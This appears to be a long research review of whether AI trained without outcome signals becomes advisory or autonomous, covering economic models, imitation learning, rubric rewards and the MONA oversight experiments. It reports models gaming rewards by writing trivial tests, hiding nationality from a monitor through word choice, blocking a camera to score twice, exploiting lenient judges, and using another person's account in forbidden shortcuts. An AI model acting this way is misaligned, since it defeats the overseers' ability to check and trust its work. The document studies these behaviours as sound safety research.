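Catalini and colleagues also expect supervision to weaken over time. Automating junior work removes the practice through which people become expert checkers. The checks also produce corrections, review comments and audit records that can train the next system. In a fuzzy domain, those records would give developers a process-based signal from the firms that delegate, even without an outcome signal. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini thinks calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to withstand competitive pressure.

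However, the simplified model settles much of the original dispute by assumption. In it, a long feedback delay makes a task more expensive to check but not to automate, so enough computing power eventually makes every task cheap to automate. Wei's verifier's law implies that slow feedback should also make training harder. Market entry would then remain expensive both to automate and to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Pure Tacit Zone". Their fuller version partly allows for this. It treats business strategy as a task that depends on many variables that are costly to measure, and it delays automation of the hardest tasks until private data is available. Wu's slides for a July 2026 town hall, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), draw the line at whether work is measurable and has a feedback loop, which is close to Wei's position. The model is good evidence about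 what firms would do with cheap agents in fuzzy domains, but it does not establish that such agents will exist.

### RAND's two worlds

In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much growth might depend on the choice between tools and agents. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely and multiply as computing gets cheaper. The main difference is that labour in Tool World consists only of human workers, while in Agent World it also includes the number of AI agents multiplied by their productivity relative to a person.

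Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

By 2045 the economy in Agent World was on average 3.55 times as large as in Tool World. Tool World had the larger economy in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The difference depended most on how many agents a unit of computing power could support.

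These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy held back by the size of its human population. He also assumed that agents are safe and aligned, and that the economy adjusts to them without friction. Every agent in the simulations is at least as productive as an average worker, though he acknowledges that existing systems may not be. The model leaves out how developers train agents and what it costs to check their work, so it cannot show whether an agent trained without outcome signals would reach the assumed productivity in strategy or hiring.

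One of Sytsma's findings makes fuzzy work more important. The large gains appeared only when agents made up more than about 90% of the research workforce, and shares between 10% and 50% brought only small improvements. If choosing research directions, which is fuzzy work, kept many people in research, most of the projected advantage would disappear. The figures also describe whole economies, which gives governments and investors a reason to want agents. A purchasing manager decides based on her own costs, so her reason has to come from a calculation like the one about contracts.

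### Buyers who cannot judge the work

The manufacturer in that calculation knew that 12% of the unchecked contracts would go wrong, but in a fuzzy domain it would have to guess the rate. If it guessed 30%, it would expect to pay $610 per contract and would keep the employee, who costs $500. Fuzziness can therefore reduce demand for delegation as well as making training harder. But uncertainty doesn't always prevent delegation. A firm that considered 12% and 30% equally likely would expect to pay $430, and would still delegate unless it particularly disliked risk.

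Cunningham (2025) gives a reason to expect weak demand for AI-generated ideas that nobody can check. *LLM verification* sketches a model, which he calls "very hasty", of someone who has many ideas and must spend effort to learn the value of each. Extra ideas are worth more when they are easier to check. By the same reasoning, a system that writes a hundred plans for entering a market may be worth little more than one that writes three if the directors can't tell which plans are good. He also points out that AI makes polished documents easy to produce, so readers can no longer infer much about quality from good writing and may rely more on reputation. A new vendor with an excellent strategy agent would then struggle to prove that its agent is better than a bad one.

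Cunningham is nevertheless optimistic about checking. He predicts that documents will come with checklists verified by several AI models, showing, for example, whether a legal memo's citations are accurate or a tax return follows the rules. This would make it easier to delegate parts of many jobs. He expects less help with what he calls external properties, which depend on facts about the world rather than human judgement. For example, a checklist could confirm that the manufacturer's plan is consistent, but not that foreign customers will buy the product. Catalini and colleagues add that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check, so a completed checklist could make buyers too confident.

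People already delegate much work they cannot judge. Shareholders let chief executives set strategy, and companies pay consultants whose advice they never properly test. If the manufacturer cannot tell whether its own employee negotiates well, the AI system's uncertain quality is less of a disadvantage. Employees risk their careers and consultants risk their reputations, so buyers may want AI vendors to have something similar at stake. Catalini and colleagues expect a business to develop in guaranteeing and insuring agents' work. Such guarantees could restore demand without giving developers a new outcome signal, though an insurer would need some record of failures to set a price.

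Refusing to delegate also does little to protect a director who can't tell a good memo from a bad one. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems as oracles to which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions. These systems would formally be advisers, but the executives would in effect have delegated the decisions to them.

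Narayanan's account is better known as a case for slow change. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a paper and book project with Sayash Kapoor, he distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of products, and their spread through society. He describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that model evaluations do not show whether a product is useful. On this view, a model could pass a strategy test years before firms found a dependable way to give it a budget.

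Some of the delay would occur even if training worked perfectly. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, supposes that people can explain a task to an agent and that the agent really tries to do it. Even then, the agent must cope with other parties' strategies, get information from colleagues who may prefer to hide it, and win permission from partners, customers and regulators. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that agents had negotiated and no person could understand. He compares this to farming in 1885. A farmer then could foresee driving to market but not tractors, which mattered more and needed new implements, mechanics and larger farms. He expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years.

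### What each view predicts

A shortage of autonomous agents in strategy or hiring could have several explanations, and the evidence on each would look different.

| Evidence | Missing signals keep AI advisory | Demand brings delegation anyway | Buyers avoid what they cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without outcome signals | People keep deciding | Approvals fall as costs fall | People keep deciding, especially when stakes are high |
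| Tests on whole projects | Agents do much worse than advisers | Agents are good enough to save money | Agents may do well, but buyers distrust the tests |
| Vendors' spending | Little success with substitute signals | Heavy spending on whatever makes agents saleable | Spending on checks, guarantees and insurance |
| Deployers' reasons for keeping people in charge | The system cannot see a project through | Mostly law, or habits that competition erodes | Nobody can tell whether the work is good |

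Usage data can show how often people keep the decisions, but low autonomy alone would fit both the first and last of these explanations. It would be more informative if a vendor started insuring its agent's results without changing the model. If firms then delegated strategy and the agent coped, distrust had been the obstacle. If the agent still could not finish the projects, the missing training signal would be the better explanation. New outcome signals could also help, for instance if a hiring system began to receive reliable reports on how recruits performed. On the training view, the system's skill should improve before firms give it more freedom, whereas on the demand view, firms should already have been giving it more freedom.

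## Experiments with imitation and step-by-step approval

Proponents of the training view assume that a model without outcome signals will learn to give advice, while proponents of the demand view assume that it will learn enough to be worth trusting with a whole project. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, though mostly on software, simulated chores and toy problems, not on strategy or hiring.

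### An agent from 78 demonstrations

The claim about advisers would be much stronger if imitation could only teach a model to write memos. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (*LIMI*, 2025) tested whether it can also teach a model to carry out long projects. They collected 78 requests for help with software development and with research work such as data analysis. Professional developers and researchers supplied 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes that programmers had proposed to public projects.

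Four doctoral students then worked through every request with GPT-5. A command-line program recorded the model's reasoning, its tool use, the results and the students' comments. The recordings averaged about 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the longest reached 152,000. Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5, a large model with openly available weights, to reproduce the recordings. No grader scored GLM-4.5's own attempts at this stage.

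They tested the trained model on AgencyBench, a set of ten projects with several stages each. One project is to build the board game Gomoku, starting with the board and ending with a strong computer opponent. Each system had three rounds to satisfy the requirements. GLM-4.5's average score rose from 45.1 to 73.5, and the share of requests it completed within three rounds rose from 47.4% to 74.6%. Training the same model on 10,000 demonstrations from an existing collection raised its score only to 47.8. Two other collections, of 7,610 and 260 demonstrations, lowered its score, so the choice of demonstrations evidently mattered far more than their number.

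This is good evidence that imitation can increase operational autonomy, but the experiment also benefited from outcome signals. GLM-4.5's developers had already built it to work with tools, and it completed almost half of the requests before the extra training. GPT-5, which it imitated, had learned partly by reinforcement learning. The students also repeated each request until they and GPT-5 succeeded, so every recording showed a success. Selecting recordings of market entries this way would mean waiting years for the results. Without waiting, a developer would have to choose which managers to record by reputation, or ask reviewers which recordings looked good.

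The gain may also be specific to this kind of project. Xiao and colleagues' example of a typical user request is a Gomoku project built in stages, much like the one in the benchmark, which suggests that the demonstrations resembled the test. On seven other measures of coding and tool use, the model's average rose only from about 42 to 46. The paper gives the second figure as 57.2, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists. When the model worked without the command-line program, its average on these measures rose from 48.7 to 50.0.

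### Why mistakes accumulate

Long tasks are hard for imitators because one mistake can lead to others. If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). How much an error matters depends on what the agent does after it.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends a shipment to the wrong port. The managers whose records it learned from may never have made that mistake, so the records may not show how to correct it. The agent is now in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to choose badly again, which takes it even further from the records.

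Ross and Bagnell published the classical result about this in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the intuition. Let *H* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the chance of choosing differently from the expert at each step. The first error comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1). An agent that never recovers then loses that step and all the later ones, or *H* − *t* + 1 steps. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over *t* gives an expected loss of roughly *εH*²/2, as long as errors are rare. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the expected loss. The figures below apply this reasoning to an error rate of 1%.

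| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Steps lost if the agent never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |

An agent can learn to recover by practising in the situations that its own mistakes create. In a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts and an expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these answers together with the original records. For the manufacturer's agent, a manager would show how to redirect the shipments that the agent had sent to the wrong port. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces *H*² in the bound with *μH*, where *μ* is an upper limit on the loss from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards.

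If the learner can't recover from a mistake, *μ* can be as large as *H* and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise shows that asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) questions whether DAgger's success in practice has much to do with task length. Most experiments that favoured DAgger didn't control for other choices, such as the formula that measures the learner's errors.

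*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual way of training a language model on demonstrations is closely related to the copying that the theory describes, so these results bear on today's models. But they don't show that language models must fail at long tasks. The recordings in *LIMI* included errors that GPT-5 and the students then repaired, so a model could learn to recover from some errors by copying alone.

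DAgger also needs no outcome signal. An expert has to say what she would do next, and she can do that for a market entry whose results are years away. The obstacles in a fuzzy domain are the time this takes her and any mistakes she makes. Accumulating errors are therefore a reason to expect poor agents from imitation that uses little expert time, but they don't mean that the lack of outcome signals must keep AI systems advisers.

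### Learning to choose between actions

Demonstrations show a model what to do but not what is wrong with the alternatives. Agentic Critical Training (ACT), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Critical Training*, is meant to teach this as well. They took records of experts' actions and asked the model, before ACT training, what it would have done at each step. They paired its suggestion with the expert's action, put the two in random order, and had the model reason about which was better. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the expert's action. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so the model could reach the choice in its own way.

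ACT is a preparatory stage, after which the model learned to produce the experts' actions by ordinary imitation. Some versions were then trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks. Liu and colleagues tested two small models on household chores described in text, online shopping and simple science experiments. The results for one, Qwen3-8B, show what each stage contributed. The first two columns of scores are percentages of tasks completed, and the last is an average score out of 100.

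| Training | Chores | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then outcome-based training | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, imitation, then outcome-based training | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Across both models and all three kinds of task, ACT improved on plain imitation by an average of 5.85 points. It still added 4.12 points when outcome-based training followed. The comparison with longer imitation shows that extra training time does not explain the gain, especially on the science tasks. But combining imitation with outcome-based training usually worked better than combining it with ACT. For Qwen3-8B, the ACT combination was ahead only on science, and for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the outcome-based combination was ahead on all three kinds of task.

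ACT is still mostly imitation. The model learns through rewards, and it learns to reject actions as well as produce them, but training always treats the expert's choice as correct. If the model suggests a better action than the expert's, training penalises it for preferring its own suggestion. Liu and colleagues assume that this is rare, which is reasonable when the tasks are chores with a fixed list of actions and the suggestions come from a general-purpose model with no special training. The assumption is weaker for decisions about entering a market, because nobody would know whether the manager in the records had chosen well. The experts' records in the study also came only from successful attempts, as in *LIMI*.

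These experiments give little support to the idea that a model trained by imitation can only advise. Copying recorded actions produces systems that act over many steps, and ACT makes them better at it. Outcome signals improved the agents further and also helped to select the demonstrations. A developer in a fuzzy domain could still build agents, but without outcome signals for either purpose, they would probably be less reliable.

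### Approval in advance and reward hacking

The best-controlled evidence on whether the training signal affects goal pursuit comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. It focuses on hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. A model that learns such a hack is choosing actions for their expected results, which is part of goal pursuit.

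MONA changes what training gives an action credit for:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: credit = the action's own reward + the rewards that follow from it later
- MONA: credit = the action's own reward + an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be

The overseer looks ahead, so the model can still learn to prepare for later steps. This is the approval in advance that Byrnes analysed. He expected it to remove the incentive to set up later rewards, and the experiments tested whether it does.

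In one experiment, a model from Google's Gemini family first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both versions were scored the same way at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the code could affect how the model learned to write tests.

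In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality covertly through its choice of words. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, then based its decisions on these descriptions. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality, and swapping the nationalities didn't affect its performance.

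The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In a small neural-network version, the ordinarily trained agent used this trick 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed these figures from data the original team had released. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

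The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model then made the right decision. The model in training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy picked up the signal. Reviewers of the manufacturer's strategy would avoid this problem simply because the results come years later. But a developer might build a simulated market and base its approval on the simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to lose most of MONA's benefit.

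Good approval is also hard to obtain. The approval in the grid experiment was calculated from the desired behaviour, and no one could do that calculation for a strategy. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. His best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He attributes the failure to very short training, about 1,500 steps compared with around a million in the original. His pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval would work with proper training.

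Farquhar and colleagues, like Byrnes, expect approval in advance to reduce performance somewhat, because an overseer would be unlikely to approve moves as surprising as AlphaGo's. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can still mostly detect and correct.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. It removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would create, but not goals that a model acquired earlier. If earlier training has made the model inclined to cheat, it may still cheat.

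These results support a narrow version of step 3 of the four-step claim, because changing only the training signal changed whether a model learned to set up its own later rewards. The results don't support step 4. Approval in advance changed what the MONA models aimed for, but they still wrote the code, made the loan decisions and moved the boxes, and they took as many actions without a person as the other models did.

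### Comparing goal pursuit in finished models

The MONA experiments used situations that researchers had designed to elicit bad behavior from the model. It is harder to tell whether training signals have made ordinary language models more or less inclined to pursue goals. In 2025, He and colleagues published a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue *instrumental goals*, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, which help with almost any other aim. The benchmark has 76 tasks, and a judge model decides whether each answer shows reasoning toward such goals.

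Simply comparing a reasoning model trained on outcomes with a chat model trained on human feedback would not answer the question. Such models often come from different developers and differ in size, data and base model. The reasoning model may also write out more of its thinking, which gives a judge more to object to. Training on human feedback is often reinforcement learning too, with a reward model as the grader, so the two methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

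In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided most of these problems by following a single model through training. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model was trained first on demonstrations, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked automatically.

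| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Outcome-based training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Outcome-based training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of outcome-based training | 11.8% |

This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from step 3. The model showed instrumental reasoning in a quarter of its answers after imitation, which fits Wei Dai's point that an imitator can copy goal pursuit from whoever it imitates. Training on judgements of answers then raised the rate, and outcome-based training eventually brought it below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model graded on mathematics or code has little reason to seek resources or deceive anyone, so this kind of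 training may narrow its behaviour.

The result warrants caution, partly because the drop from imitation to the final version amounts to ten tasks out of 76. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The tests capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned longer before answering, the judge may have seen less of what they planned to do. Because the stages came one after another, the figures don't show what outcome-based training would have done without the preference stage before it. Most importantly, the tasks ask for a written response to an imagined situation, and a model can describe a scheme because the question seems to invite one. In one task, an AI system organising a climate conference must explain how it would handle sceptics who plan to attend, including any steps people might not notice.

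*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models acted when given control of a computer and asked to do office-like tasks. Each task had a proper procedure and a useful shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one, an agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could get it through sooner by using somebody else's account. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the proper procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

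This shows that some current models at least occasionally look for a forbidden way around an obstacle. The study did not compare training methods, so we can't tell from it which part of their training is responsible. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so a comparison between a few outcome-trained models and a few others could find a large difference simply because of which developers' models it included.

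Low rates also make such comparisons harder. *SysAdmin* (2026) found power-seeking in an average of 1.82% of system administration tasks. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,250 tasks per model to detect even a doubling with the usual statistical confidence, more than 16 times as many as InstrumentalEval has.

The MONA experiments deserve the most weight on goal pursuit because they tested the effect of changing one thing. They show that approval in advance can keep a model from learning certain multi-step schemes. The evidence from finished models doesn't support the broader idea that imitation and approval produce systems with little goal pursuit, but it is too weak to refute it. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with MONA and one with ordinary reinforcement learning, and then give both the office tasks with the proper procedure blocked.

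## Experiments that turn expert judgement into a reward

Step 2 of the claim assumes that developers who lack outcome signals can't make much use of reinforcement learning, and so must fall back on imitation or step-by-step approval. Their main substitute for outcome signals is the rubric reward. Getting an expert's opinion of one memo is slow and expensive, but developers can use a list of what the expert looks for to score thousands of memos overnight. Researchers have now trained models this way on medical advice, fiction, law and finance.

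### From a checklist to a training score

For the manufacturer's market-entry memo, experts would first write a list of criteria and give each a weight. A model can also write the list, usually by working from an example of a good answer. The model in training then writes several memos on the same question, and a judge model decides whether each memo meets each criterion. A memo's score is the share of the total weight that it earns. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula as

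- *r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *c* is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not. Here are four invented memos with invented weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Names the likely competitors | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
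| Estimates the cost of withdrawing | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sets a date to review the decision | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Most of the experiments below then use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the attempts with one another:

- advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The four memos' scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, so their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the model more likely to write memo A and less likely to write memo D, and barely changes how likely it is to write B or C.

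The method doesn't identify which part of memo A was good, so it reinforces every word equally, including any padding. Memos B and C count as equally good, although B omits the cost of withdrawing and C omits the size of the market. A director might think one omission much worse than the other, but the model will learn that only if somebody weighted the criteria accordingly. Because no memo set a review date, the model learns nothing from that criterion in this round.

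### Medical answers without patients

Gunjal and colleagues tried this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. For each question, larger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, acted as the judge.

In the simplest alternative, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. Rubric training beat this by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The best version showed the judge the criteria and asked for a single overall rating instead of using the weighted sum above. This suggests that fixed weights miss some of what a judge can detect in an answer.

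In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

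This is some evidence against step 2, because reinforcement learning did much better than imitating experts even though nobody followed a patient to see whether the advice worked.

The HealthBench gains may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and testing, so a model that learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on both. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable because those questions have known answers, but it is much smaller.

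The reference answers also matter, since model-written criteria lost about four points without them. In medicine, a reference answer can draw on outcome data that others have already collected in clinical trials. The manufacturer's reference answer would be a consultant's old memo, and perhaps nobody knows whether it was any good.

### Stories that people preferred

Fiction is a harder test because it has no reference answer. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories without human feedback or help from a stronger model. They relied on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. To check that this was true of Qwen3-4B, they first had it write several stories for the same prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred these picks to single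 attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew when Qwen3-4B had more stories to choose from.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model compared the new stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. Motwani and colleagues started with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps, always giving half of the total weight to the newest one. They added criteria this quickly because, when they trained on a single criterion such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

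Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Their preferences are stronger evidence than another model's ratings, since a model judge may share the biases of the one used in training. The method also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric in the style of Gunjal and colleagues.

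The fiction and medical results together are enough to reject the "must" in step 2. Developers can use reinforcement learning on work that has no outcome signal and get answers that people prefer. These results don't settle whether it also teaches good judgement about strategy. A story has largely succeeded if a reader enjoys it, so a reader's opinion is close to what the writer wants. But the manufacturer's directors may enjoy a memo and still lose money by following it. Bowkis and colleagues likewise count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and doubt that success there will carry over to the others.

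The fiction results also raise a doubt about scoring answers one at a time. One of the model judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of pairs, but gave them a slightly lower rubric score, 40.0 against 40.8.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that a fixed checklist with a weighted sum can't separate good open-ended answers well enough. Their judge identifies how two answers differ, then writes criteria for that difference and scores each from −2 to +2. If one memo proposes a joint venture and the other proposes exporting through a distributor, the judge might compare them on control, capital at risk and speed, but not on whether they name the competitors, since both do. The drawback is that nobody can review the criteria in advance, although people can edit the general guidelines that the judge uses to write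 them.

### Partial credit, and tasks that look ungradable

Group-relative training learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. This happens often with pass-or-fail grading, especially on hard tasks. If a model has probability *p* of passing and makes *G* attempts, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

- *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that a model with a 10% pass rate has about a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts at a task. With a pass/fail reward, nearly half of the groups of attempts would therefore teach the model nothing on the tasks where it most needs to improve. Scoring attempts against a rubric's criteria helps because one failed attempt can still be better than another.

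Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard sought this benefit with very little expert time. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search system will find the right documents. Experts need to grade only about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. Their explanations become four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning and the important names. A judge model scores rewrites on these criteria, and training combines that score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

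| Reward | Groups with something to learn from | Answer found in top three documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail on the search result | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result and expert criteria | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The finer search score gave the model far more to learn from, but the rewritten questions did no better than the originals. Only the expert criteria improved the results, by about two points. So a detailed score isn't enough if it doesn't reflect what makes the work good.

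The study is weaker evidence about finance than its framing suggests, because Bansal and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a general collection of search questions with known answers. The automatic part of the reward used those answers, so they showed that a hundred or so expert judgements can improve a reward that already includes a check on results. The manufacturer would need the judgements to replace that check.

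Partial credit also changes which tasks look trainable. In the forum experiment, for example, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each had three attempts at reproducing a published experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. One program argues for the wrong digit, and a judge that sees only six pixels decides who wins. The experimenter scored every attempt against 14 requirements.

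The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. On a pass-or-fail test, almost every attempt before GPT-5 would have failed, so the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater helpful. The experimenter concludes that in 2023 this task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

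Some strategy work could be in the same position today. If every plan a model writes for the foreign market is useless, reviewers will have trouble saying which is least bad, and people may blame the field rather than the model. But the evidence comes from one task and 36 attempts, one person wrote the requirements, and nobody trained a model on the scores. The task also had errors that any reviewer would recognize, such as a missing minus sign, whereas the directors could disagree indefinitely about whether a joint venture was a mistake.

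### How good the judge has to be

A judge model has to check every criterion in every attempt, so its price matters. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of judge models, then had three leading models grade the results. These tasks are closer than most to the advice the manufacturer wants.

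Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge scored on average one point lower than models trained with the best judge for each task. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the leading models. On one sample of medical tasks, grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper option lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, and by 6.2 on one set of medical questions.

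A judge's agreement with the leading models poorly predicted how well it would train another model. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it as judge scored 0.37 on a medical test, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok 4.20. Very weak judges could still make a model worse, and one left the smallest model scoring well below where it had started.

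The cost of judging therefore looks like a minor obstacle. But the final graders were also AI models, and they used the same kind of criteria as the judges in training. Two people checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, which suggests that Claude applied the criteria correctly but not that the criteria describe good legal advice.

Some mistakes by a judge are more harmful than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

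- judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, skews the reward in the same direction every time, so the model can learn to exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family regrades the answers. If the training judge is just more lenient, its scores will stay above the stronger judge's by a steady amount. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers.

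Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this happens. They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three leading models check whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. The table gives the share of these criteria that all three rejected as unmet, weighted by importance.

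| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the panel disagreed with most of what the weaker judge newly counted as progress in either field. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. It was still higher than before training, so the earlier gains with GPT-4o-mini may be real, but longer training would have been a mistake.

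Both judges tended to fail in the same ways. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. A memo might get full marks for "estimates the cost of withdrawing and says who would pay it" after giving only the cost. In other cases the judge read a claim into the answer that wasn't there, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the precise point.

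One of several partial remedies is to give the judge less to do. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, where some criteria have exact answers and others don't. For an exact criterion, a model only copies the relevant value out of the response, without seeing the right answer, and an ordinary program checks it. A judge model scores the other criteria. A response that fails an essential criterion scores zero overall, even if it meets all the less important ones.

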